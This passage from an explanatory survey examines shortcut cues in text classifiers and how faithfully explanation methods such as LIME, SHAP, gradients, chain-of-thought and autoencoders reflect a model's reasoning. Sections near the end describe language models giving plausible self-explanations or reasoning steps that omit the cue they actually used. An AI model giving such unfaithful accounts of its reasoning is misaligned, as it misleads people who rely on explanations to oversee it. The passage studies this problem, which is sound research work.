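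Suppose a review says, "The acting is superb. 8/10." If an editor changes only "superb" to "dreadful", a classifier that reads only ratings will give both versions the same label. But an editor who wants the negative review to sound believable may also change the rating to 3/10. The classifier will then label both versions correctly, and the contrast set won't reveal the shortcut.

Gardner and colleagues found this kind of weakness in the contrast set for IMDb. Every edit reversed the label, and single words were about as predictive in the edited reviews as in the originals, presumably because the editors had replaced praise with criticism. A classifier that just adds up the sentiment of individual words could do well on both sets of reviews.

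Edits to BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about paragraphs, worked better. For a typical word, about 43% of the edits changed the label, and almost no word in the edited questions was a significant clue to the answer. This fits a calculation by Gardner and colleagues, which found that edits remove single-word clues if, for each word, they change the label half the time. The calculation assumes, among other things, that different words change independently, which they admit is unrealistic for human edits.

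### The average and the worst group

It's also possible to look for shortcuts without editing any texts. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, groups examples by their label and by an attribute that a classifier might wrongly use. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

In the earlier two-cue example, the word-only and rating-only classifiers were both 90% accurate. If we group the reviews by their label and rating, the word-only classifier is 90% accurate in every group. The rating-only classifier is always right when the rating matches the label and always wrong when it doesn't, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

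Ravuru and Srivastava measured BERT's accuracy on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They used 16 groups, one for each combination of a label and one of eight identities mentioned in the comments, such as Muslim or LGBTQ. BERT was 92.6% accurate overall and 77.7% accurate on average across the 16 groups, but only 59.0% accurate on its worst group, toxic comments that mentioned Christians.

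RoBERTa did even worse, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.7%. It had done much better than BERT on HANS, so a model that avoids one shortcut may still rely on another.

The researchers then retrained BERT's final layer on data with balanced labels for texts with and without each cue. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell slightly to 91.0%. Someone comparing only overall accuracy would have preferred the original model.

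Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if somebody has thought of a relevant way to group the texts. The groups may also be small. In MNLI, the worst of six groups contains just 87 neutral pairs with a negation. BERT is 62% accurate on them, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

A low score doesn't always mean that a classifier used the attribute that defines the group. Toxic comments about religion might be harder to recognise than other toxic comments, for example because more of them are sarcastic. Editing out the religious words would help distinguish these explanations.

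### Large language models as classifiers

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards. A larger language model can classify texts from a prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", without further training. If the labels are right, it is natural to assume that the model followed the instruction.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for prompts that were unrelated to a task but still helped a model solve it. Across seven benchmarks and four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, these prompts often matched or outperformed standard ones. Other prompts made models repeatedly choose the first answer option without telling them to. High accuracy with a sensible prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on what the prompt said. However, the benchmarks covered reasoning and question answering, so the results may not apply to text classification.

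Fine-tuning a large model on a few labelled texts can leave the intended rule ambiguous. If all ten positive reviews in the training set have high ratings, you can't tell from the labels whether the model should recognise praise or read the ratings. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) addresses this by turning a written description of the intended rule into an additional training objective.

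*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) says that large language models often perform well by exploiting spurious correlations. It cites earlier work for this claim and contributes a fine-tuning method that removes selected neurons from one layer.

Ravuru and Srivastava looked for possible shortcuts in RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models (models that predict which of several answers people would prefer). In one part of the data, answers longer than 300 words were much more common among the rejected answers, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In the safety part, refusal phrases in replies to requests for personal information were much more common among the preferred answers, with an odds ratio of 161. They didn't test whether any reward model used these cues. Refusing may also be the correct response to such a request, so the refusal cue isn't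 necessarily a shortcut.

### Which cues are shortcuts?

Researchers disagree about what makes a cue spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) found four main meanings of the term in machine-learning papers. A correlation may be called spurious because it doesn't generalise to new data (44% of papers), isn't relevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%), or isn't something a person would use (18%). Some papers used more than one meaning.

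Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that in a language-understanding task, no single word should provide any information about the label. With two labels, each should be 50% likely given any one word. "Amazing" may appear in a sarcastic review or after "not", so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

They explain the correlations in real data with a simple model of human bias. Suppose people start from balanced data but discard a negative text containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. The share of texts with "amazing" that are positive is then 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more texts in the same way won't bring the share back to 50%, but it will make the bias easier to detect.

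Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition treats very different correlations alike. If 80% of the comments about pizza in a set of restaurant reviews are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative, then "pizza" predicts a positive label, just as "delicious" does. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment of a sentence, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" usually does. A classifier that learned both correlations would be misled by "pizza" in a town that prefers sushi, but could still rely on "delicious".

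A word can also matter without being predictive by itself. In the earlier example of four short verdicts, "not" appeared equally often under both labels, yet adding or removing it reversed the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that correlations alone can't identify harmful shortcuts, so people must also use their knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that the most common kind of supposedly spurious feature in language tasks does affect the label.

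Schwartz and Stanovsky object that balancing single words doesn't remove every shortcut. A classifier could memorise that "very good" is positive and then get "not very good" wrong. But balancing every combination of words would leave a classifier nothing to learn. They also consider some of these correlations useful, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. For example, people assume that someone who receives a gift is probably happy.

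The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" helps a system meant to classify film reviews accurately, but they reject it as evidence that a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. One could therefore argue that any cue is a legitimate reason if it stays reliable wherever people use the classifier. "Posting" would then be a good cue for sorting more messages from the same newsgroups but a shortcut for classifying religious web pages.

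Reliability can't be the only criterion, though. Even if comments that mention a religion were always more likely to be toxic, flagging a harmless comment because it contains the word "Muslim" would be unfair to its author. In CivilComments, editing out religious words and any other cues present reduced the probability BERT assigned to "toxic" by 43 percentage points on average.

Editing out insults like "idiot" and "stupid" reduced the probability even more, by 67 points. UNMASK counts these words as a shortcut too, but most people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic. The edits can show that BERT relies on a cue, but a person has to decide whether that cue is a valid reason for the label.

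## Whether an explanation describes the classifier

Step 5 of the argument from accuracy is that the explanation of a decision shows the classifier's reasons for it. This can be false even when the classifier is accurate and uses no shortcuts, because LIME and similar programs can make mistakes of their own.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. Faithfulness, which Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

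A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will probably produce plausible text, but nothing in its training makes that text match what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that it describes how the model made the prediction.

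Readers can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who knew how the model reached its output wouldn't need an explanation. The true labels don't help either. Suppose a classifier labels the sarcastic review "Superb, two hours I'll never get back" positive because of its first word. A faithful explanation would highlight "superb", and marking that explanation down because the review is negative would be a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise researchers to keep both human judgements and true labels out of faithfulness tests.

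An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept more of the correct predictions and reject more of the wrong ones, even though the highlights don't show how the classifier made its predictions.

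Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, rather than treating explanations as either faithful or not. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews, for example, but not for question answering. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" because an explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs.

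### Four combinations

Two classifiers label the review "The acting is superb! 8/10" as positive. The first uses only the rating and labels 90% of reviews correctly. The second labels a review as positive if it contains an exclamation mark, and is correct for 50% of reviews. The table shows a faithful and an unfaithful explanation for each classifier.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
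|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier (reads ratings) | Highlights "8/10" | Highlights "superb" |
| Inaccurate classifier (looks for exclamation marks) | Highlights "!" | Highlights "superb" |

A performance check distinguishes the rows without using the explanation. To distinguish the columns, someone could change "superb" to "dreadful" and rerun the classifiers. Neither output would change, so "superb" can't be the reason for either decision.

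Accuracy and faithfulness can also change separately. Replacing LIME with a random-number generator would make the explanations unfaithful but leave accuracy at 90%. Reversing all the true labels would cut accuracy to 10% without changing how faithful the explanations are.

Highlighting "superb" is wrong for both classifiers, though most readers would find it the most convincing of the three highlights. The table proves only that a classifier's accuracy doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. Experiments would be needed to show whether accurate classifiers tend to get more faithful explanations in practice.

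### When the explanation highlights a shortcut

Suppose an explanation highlights "8/10", and the builder knows only that the classifier is 90% accurate. The classifier may rely on ratings, in which case the explanation has revealed a real fault. Or it may rely on sentiment words, and the explanation may be wrong, perhaps because LIME tried too few altered copies. The accuracy figure is equally consistent with both possibilities.

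If the classifier is at fault, the builder should remove the ratings from the training texts and retrain it. If the explanation is at fault, retraining would waste time, and the builder might throw away a good classifier. The builder can usually find out which is at fault by changing "8/10" to "3/10" and running the classifier again, because the output would change only if the classifier uses the rating.

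The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the classifier relies on ratings but the explanation highlights "superb", the explanation looks right, so people probably won't investigate.

### Agreement with the labels and with the classifier

LIME's small model has a score for how closely it matches the classifier. This score is easy to confuse with the classifier's accuracy. ELI5's tutorial reports both for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into four topics. The classifier labelled 89.0% of the test posts correctly. The tutorial explains why the classifier assigned a post about kidney stones to medicine, with a probability of 0.995. On new altered copies of that post, the small model chose the same label as the classifier 98.6% of the time, with copies closer to the original counting for more.

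If f is the classifier, g the small model and y the true label, the two figures are:

- accuracy = share of test posts x for which f(x) = y
- agreement = weighted share of altered copies z for which g(z) = f(z)

Jacovi and Goldberg call this kind of agreement "fidelity". The 98.6% applies to one post, and it could have been just as high if the classifier had misclassified that post.

The tutorial also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the small model's probabilities are from the classifier's and is 0 if they match. It then tries to make the method fail, always on the same post:

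| What the classifier uses | How LIME altered the post | Classifier's accuracy | Small model's agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs, condensed to 100 numbers | Deleted words | 0.890 | 0.986 | 0.020 |
| Runs of four or five characters | Deleted words | 0.881 | 0.924 | 0.020 |
| Runs of four or five characters | Altered characters, 5,000 copies | 0.881 | 0.557 | 0.221 |
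| Runs of four or five characters | Altered characters, 50,000 copies | 0.881 | 0.860 | 0.060 |
| Runs of four or five characters | Replaced at most three characters | 0.881 | 0.999 | 0.710 |
| The word "medication" and whether the text length is odd | Deleted words | Not applicable | 0.791 | 0.331 |

The last classifier is artificial. LIME correctly identified "medication" as important but couldn't represent the length rule, and the low agreement was a sign that something was missing.

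The second row is more worrying because LIME's explanation looked fairly sensible but differed from the correct one, which the tutorial could work out directly because that classifier just adds up a weight for each run of characters. LIME's explanation had an agreement of 92.4% and the same KL divergence as the good explanation in the first row. When LIME altered single characters instead of words, only the first part of "medication" was important. A reader of the word-level explanation might expect replacing "medication" with "medicine" to remove the effect, but the classifier would still find the run "medic".

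Agreement can be high here because LIME tests the small model on the same kind of altered text it learned from. If every copy either keeps "medication" whole or lacks it, the copies provide no evidence about which part of the word matters. The fifth row has a similar problem because replacing at most three characters left nearly every copy classified as medicine, so the small model could score 99.9% by always giving that answer. The KL divergence revealed this failure, but the tutorial warns that the scores may not reveal a wrong assumption about what the classifier uses.

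### Deleting the highlighted words

A more direct test is to delete the highlighted words and see what the classifier does. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text collections, define two measures for this:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label j on the full text x, r is the set of highlighted words, and x∖r is the text without them. Suppose the probability of j is 0.92 on the full text, 0.55 without the highlighted words, and 0.88 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04.

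A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should make the classifier less confident. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should produce nearly the original probability. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, which would turn 0.04 into 0.96. Sufficiency scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same version.

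*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) states explicitly that the label j stays the same throughout. If deleting the words made the classifier switch to "negative" with a probability of 0.70, the comparison would still use the probability of "positive", which would be 0.30, and comprehensiveness would be 0.62.

ELI5's tutorial runs a similar check on the post about kidney stones. Deleting "kidney", "stones", "medication" and three other words reduced the predicted probability of medicine from 0.995 to 0.376, a comprehensiveness of 0.62.

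The two measures detect different faults. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.92 probability of being positive if it contains either "superb" or "8/10", and 0.50 if it contains neither. Three explanations of its decision on "The acting is superb. 8/10." would score as follows:

| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" and "8/10" | 0.42 | 0 |
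| "acting" | 0 | 0.42 |

Highlighting "superb" alone gets a perfect sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness of zero, because the rating is enough to keep the probability at 0.92 when the word is removed. The zero means that the explanation is incomplete, not that the classifier doesn't use "superb".

An explanation could get a perfect sufficiency score by highlighting the whole text. To prevent this, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also score random rankings for comparison. These are their results for one film-review classifier with an F1 of 0.970:

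| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with words people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

Gradients measure how much the output would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. The last column is the area under a precision–recall curve, which is higher when the words that people marked as evidence rank near the top.

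The classifier is the same in every row, so its accuracy can't explain the differences. LIME did best on both faithfulness measures, but its agreement with people was barely better than random. Someone choosing a method by plausibility, meaning agreement with people, would have picked attention. LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness measures because it gets its scores by deleting words, and both measures reward correct predictions about the effect of deletions.

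*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* found that even the words people mark as evidence don't necessarily have good comprehensiveness or sufficiency. This makes sense, because people mark what makes the review positive, while the classifier may be using the rating.

### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting words produces strange texts. Without "drags" and "superb", the earlier film review becomes "The plot but the acting is". A classifier trained on ordinary reviews has probably never seen anything like this. Its predicted probability might fall because the deleted words mattered or because the sentence is broken.

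Feng and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, in which they repeatedly removed the word that seemed least important for as long as the prediction stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) summarises their finding that models remained confident even when only a few words were left, and that these words could look like nonsense to a person. The remaining words would get an excellent sufficiency score, but the classifier's confidence when given only those words may reveal little about how it handled the full text.

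Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, measured how unusual these texts are. They removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then compared BERT's internal representations of the altered and original passages. The distance between the two groups was 8.6 when they removed words and 4.1 when they removed sentences.

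Rychener and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered passages from originals, which is a two-sample test like those described earlier. The classifiers recognised passages with five words missing much more easily than passages with a sentence missing. The researchers therefore recommend explaining decisions by deleting and scoring whole sentences.

Sentence deletion works well for long texts, but it can't show which word in a sentence mattered, and it leaves nothing of a one-sentence review. The distances show that the altered texts are unusual, but a classifier may still handle unusual texts sensibly, so the distances don't prove that word deletion gives wrong answers.

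Another response is to retrain the model. ROAR, a benchmark for image classifiers that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, deletes the most important features from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on the remaining features, and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new model is trained on examples with features deleted, such examples are no longer unusual for it. DeYoung and colleagues compare their own measures with ROAR but keep the original model.

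Retraining tests a different classifier from the one being explained. Suppose the original uses only ratings, and an explanation correctly highlights them. A new classifier trained on the text without ratings can learn to use the sentiment words and still reach 90%. The test would then show no loss of accuracy, which would wrongly suggest that the original didn't use the ratings.

Builders can avoid this by hiding random words in some of the training texts from the start. The finished classifier has then already been trained on texts with gaps, so they can test it without replacing it. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) report results that suggest this can make a large difference. They trained models to answer questions about pictures and tested them on the full pictures and on versions showing only the relevant objects.

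| Training | Accuracy on full pictures | Accuracy with relevant objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | 71.4% | 48.8% |
| Full pictures and pictures with random parts hidden | 71.7% | 73.6% |

Both models received the same information in the last column, so the first model's low score was probably due mostly to the unfamiliar gaps. But to use this solution, someone who already has a classifier in use would have to train a new one and explain that instead.

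A classifier can also be designed so that nobody has to delete anything. One part selects a few words, and another predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat the selected words as faithful by construction, which is right in the sense that the second part has no other input. But the first part receives the whole text, and in principle it could learn to select a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The punctuation would then determine the label without showing how the classifier recognised praise. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that a model's "inherent interpretability" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

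### Accuracy and explanation quality together

Ying and colleagues compared accuracy with plausibility across many trained models. They measured plausibility by how closely a model's ranking of picture regions matched the reference annotations. The correlation was 0.14, which means differences in plausibility account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.33, so there may be no relationship.

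Two of their models had almost the same accuracy but very different plausibility. One, an ordinary model, had an accuracy of 71.4% and a plausibility of 0.29. The other, trained to be uncertain when it saw only irrelevant regions, had an accuracy of 71.3% and a plausibility of 0.09.

The pattern was clearer across 4 million individual predictions, with explanations grouped by faithfulness, as measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance that the prediction was correct rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with correctness.

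This is useful evidence, but it doesn't support step 5. It suggests that if an explanation is both faithful and plausible, the prediction is probably right. Step 5 is the reverse inference, that if a classifier is usually right, the explanation is faithful. The experiments also used pictures, and the results may differ for text.

Atanasova and colleagues compared text classifiers on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the important words. Their Transformer had an F1 of 0.892, compared with 0.793 for an LSTM (a network that processes a text word by word) and 0.768 for a CNN (a network that detects short patterns). The Transformer's explanations agreed best with the words people had marked, but the CNN had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of the nine explanation methods. The researchers suggest this is because the CNN is simpler.

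Their faithfulness measure hides more and more of the highest-scoring words and records how the model's performance against the true labels changes. This weakens the comparison, because the result depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with. That dependence is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using true labels.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, avoided this problem. They trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights applicants alleged had been violated. They trained five ordinary models and five with an added penalty intended to reduce social stereotypes.

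Average F1 barely changed, from 0.670 to 0.656, which is within the variation between training runs. But when the researchers kept only the 10% of the text that SHAP scored highest and masked the rest, the average sufficiency score (lower is better) rose from 0.128 to 0.180, and it rose in all five pairs of models. A penalty built from randomly paired words had much the same effect, so stereotypes did not cause the worse scores.

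We can't be sure that the explanations themselves got worse. For the penalised models, sufficiency was 0.160 with 1% of the text kept, 0.170 with 5% and 0.180 with 10%. Keeping more of the important words should normally bring the output closer to the original, but here the output moved further away. The penalty may have changed how the models respond to heavily masked text. El Kacemi and colleagues don't settle on a cause, and they suggest measures that don't use masking.

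Poor accuracy can also make faithfulness harder to measure. DeYoung and colleagues found that for models that performed poorly, explanations often scored little better than random rankings. On their collection of medical trial reports, where F1 was only 0.429, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006, compared with −0.001 for random ranking. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) says that the use of faithfulness measures on poorly performing models is under-researched, and that faithfulness will probably be hard to detect when a model doesn't rely on specific signals.

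The likely reason is that some poor classifiers hardly respond to any change in the text. If the probability always stays between 0.48 and 0.52, no explanation can have a comprehensiveness above 0.04. Other poor classifiers can respond strongly. The one that relies on exclamation marks is right only half the time, but deleting the mark reverses its prediction, so a faithful explanation would score very well.

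### Whether the measures agree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency only partly agree. In DeYoung and colleagues' comparison of attention, gradients and LIME on seven text collections, LIME scores best on both measures for six collections and gradients for the other. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness for all seven collections but on sufficiency for only two, so the measures give different second places for the other five. In El Kacemi and colleagues' experiment, sufficiency got clearly worse while comprehensiveness hardly changed.

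*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". One way is to check whether the word scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for a baseline, such as an empty text. Methods that guarantee this equality pass automatically. In the first example of an attribution, "superb" scored +0.34 and "the" scored zero. Swapping those scores would make the explanation badly wrong without changing the total.

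*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses two other measures. Consistency is the share of texts with the same explanation that also get the same prediction. Sufficiency is that share among all texts to which the explanation applies, including any that the software explains differently. DeYoung and colleagues use the name "sufficiency" for a different measure.

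For example, suppose 1,000 reviews contain "superb" and the classifier labels 900 of them positive. The software gives "contains 'superb'" as its explanation for 600 reviews, and the classifier labels 594 of those positive. For a positive prediction with this explanation, consistency is 594/600 = 99%, and sufficiency is 900/1,000 = 90%.

Both figures depend on which texts people give the classifier. On a website where reviewers often write "hardly superb", sufficiency might fall to 70% with the same classifier and explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore say that people may need to reassess faithfulness in each new setting, much as they do accuracy.

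They prove that SHAP has perfect consistency and LIME doesn't. SHAP's scores always add up to the output minus a constant, so two texts with identical explanations must have the same output. But like the check on sums, this guarantee would still hold if the scores of "superb" and "the" were swapped, so a perfectly consistent method can still credit the wrong words.

### When a language model explains itself

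A language model that classifies a review can also write its own explanation, such as "I chose 'positive' because the reviewer praises the acting." *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. It also asks whether explanations help people achieve their goals, and treats this usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

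A self-explanation doesn't deserve more trust than LIME's just because the same model produced both the label and the reason. If the model gives its label first, the explanation can't have influenced the decision. The model has also learned from a great deal of human writing, so it can produce the kind of reason a person would give even if it actually used the rating.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps before giving the label. These steps can affect the label, because the model reads them as it continues. But the model can still read the review, and it may use the rating without mentioning it in the steps.

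Researchers can test such explanations by changing the text. If the stated reason is praise for the acting, they can delete the praise and see whether the probability of "positive" falls. They can also rewrite the reasoning to end with the conclusion that the reviewer disliked the film, then let the model continue from there. If it still answers "positive", the written steps probably had little influence. If it switches to "negative", the steps had some influence, but the original reasoning may still have been incomplete.

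The measures used to evaluate this kind of explanation may themselves be unreliable. Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness. It also develops methods for writing explanations meant to be faithful and helpful, including one that uses highlighted words as a guide. If the highlights are wrong, such a method could produce a clear, convincing sentence that repeats the error.

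## Testing explanations where the answer is known

Explanations are hard to evaluate because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists this among the field's difficulties.

Researchers can get around the problem by building a case where they already know part of the answer. They can destroy what a model has learned, which leaves no learned behavior for an explanation to show. Or they can force a model to rely on one particular word, so that a correct explanation has to highlight that word.

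### Replacing the learned weights

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights. An explanation of what the network has learned should therefore change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested image classifiers this way:

1. Compute the explanation of a prediction with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the same input again.
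3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new explanation with the original.

They also ran a version that randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

Suppose a simple text classifier adds 2 points for "superb" and subtracts 1 for "drags". If an explanation method reports these weights, its output will change when they do. A program that highlights every adjective would pick out "superb" whatever the weights were, so its output can't show what the classifier learned.

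Guided backpropagation, a popular method, behaved much like the adjective program. It computes gradients but discards the negative values on the way back through the network. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. They stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, while plain gradients changed substantially.

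Integrated gradients gave mixed results. This method averages the gradients along a path from an empty baseline to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the explanation, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. In a text, this would be like highlighting the same words but scrambling which ones counted for the label and which against it.

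In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on a BERT classifier trained on the SST-2 film reviews. For images, they found that the outline came from the final multiplication by the input, and that without this step the explanations looked random after a few layers were randomized. For text, the explanations changed with or without the multiplication. Their median cosine similarity to the original explanation fell to about zero, where 1 means the same pattern of scores and 0 means no relation.

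The researchers give two reasons why text attributions were more sensitive. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, which has no visible structure like the outline of a bird in an image. The software also adds up the scores for a word's numbers to get one score per word, so positive and negative scores tend to cancel out. The evidence is thin because the main result comes from a single example with ten randomisations per layer, and the researchers checked it on only ten examples.

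### Noise also passes

A similarity of zero is also what two sets of random numbers would produce. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, therefore argue that the test can't rank explanation methods. Image researchers often compare explanations with a measure called structural similarity, which includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

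Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in the same patch of two explanations, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If the two explanations are unrelated, σ_AB is zero, and the factor is close to zero as long as C is small compared with the variances. Lower similarity counts as a better result in this test, so a random-number generator would get an excellent score.

Running a method twice on the same trained model would expose a random-number generator, because the two explanations would differ. It wouldn't help with gradients, which are the same each time. But in many networks, gradients vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which may partly explain why they do so well on this test.

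Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. Suppose the lower layers of a text classifier discard punctuation. The upper layers then can't respond to a comma, so a faithful explanation will score it zero both before and after they are randomised. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In one such image network, the outputs for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals after the researchers randomised a layer. The model was still partly the same, so its explanations should also have stayed partly the same.

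A different faithfulness test ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which had changed less under randomisation, predicted that effect much better than plain or integrated gradients did.

The choice of task can also affect whether an explanation method passes a test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test, so its failure on the original test may have been partly due to the pictures used there.

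None of these critics shows that a good explanation could ignore the weights, and Binder and colleagues accept that it should depend on them. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a method to be faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists failed sanity checks among the common failures of attribution methods and attributes them to each method's mathematical assumptions. A failure is most informative when the explanation stays the same after the whole network has been randomized, because no learned layer remains that could account for the similarity.

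### Explaining language models that have learned nothing

Some newer methods try to explain a language model's internal activations instead of scoring the words in its input. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few components, chosen from thousands. A second language model then reads passages in which a component is active and describes what they have in common, such as "words about the weather".

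To score a description, researchers can highlight words in new passages and ask a language model whether the highlights mark where the component was active. The model has only the description to judge from, so if it does much better than chance, the description fits.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on language models with random weights. They used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on several versions of each model:

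- the trained model;
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number from a distribution with the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word vectors left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which every word received a new random vector each time it occurred.

For the largest model, the description scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Someone who saw only these scores could easily have concluded that the random models had learned many meaningful concepts.

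The descriptions of the random models may have been correct. A random network still processes the same word consistently, so a component can respond reliably to "rain" even if the model has learned nothing about rain. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each component, which the usual score doesn't capture. In the random models, components tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained model, they became less tied to particular words in the later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas.

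Other experiments had different results. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also got fairly low scores for their smaller random models, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Another group found that models trained on chess games gave much more meaningful components than random models did. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to rare words, so the input already has the structure that the autoencoder is designed to find.

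Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe an activation in ordinary English instead of listing its components. One copy of the language model turns the activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. The two copies are trained to make the reconstructed activation match the original. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

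*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that this score shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a shelf number can identify a book without describing its contents.

They prefer tests that change the model's internal state and observe its output. In one experiment by the method's developers, the descriptions suggested that a model writing a couplet planned to end on "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This is better evidence than the reconstruction score, which doesn't depend on what the model does next.

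It isn't clear whether these English descriptions would pass a control with random weights. An untrained model couldn't write English, so researchers would need to train a capable model to describe the untrained one's activations. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that those activations would contain a good deal of information about the input text. A fluent description of the text might then be enough to recover the activations, even though the untrained model had no thoughts to describe.

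### Training on shuffled labels

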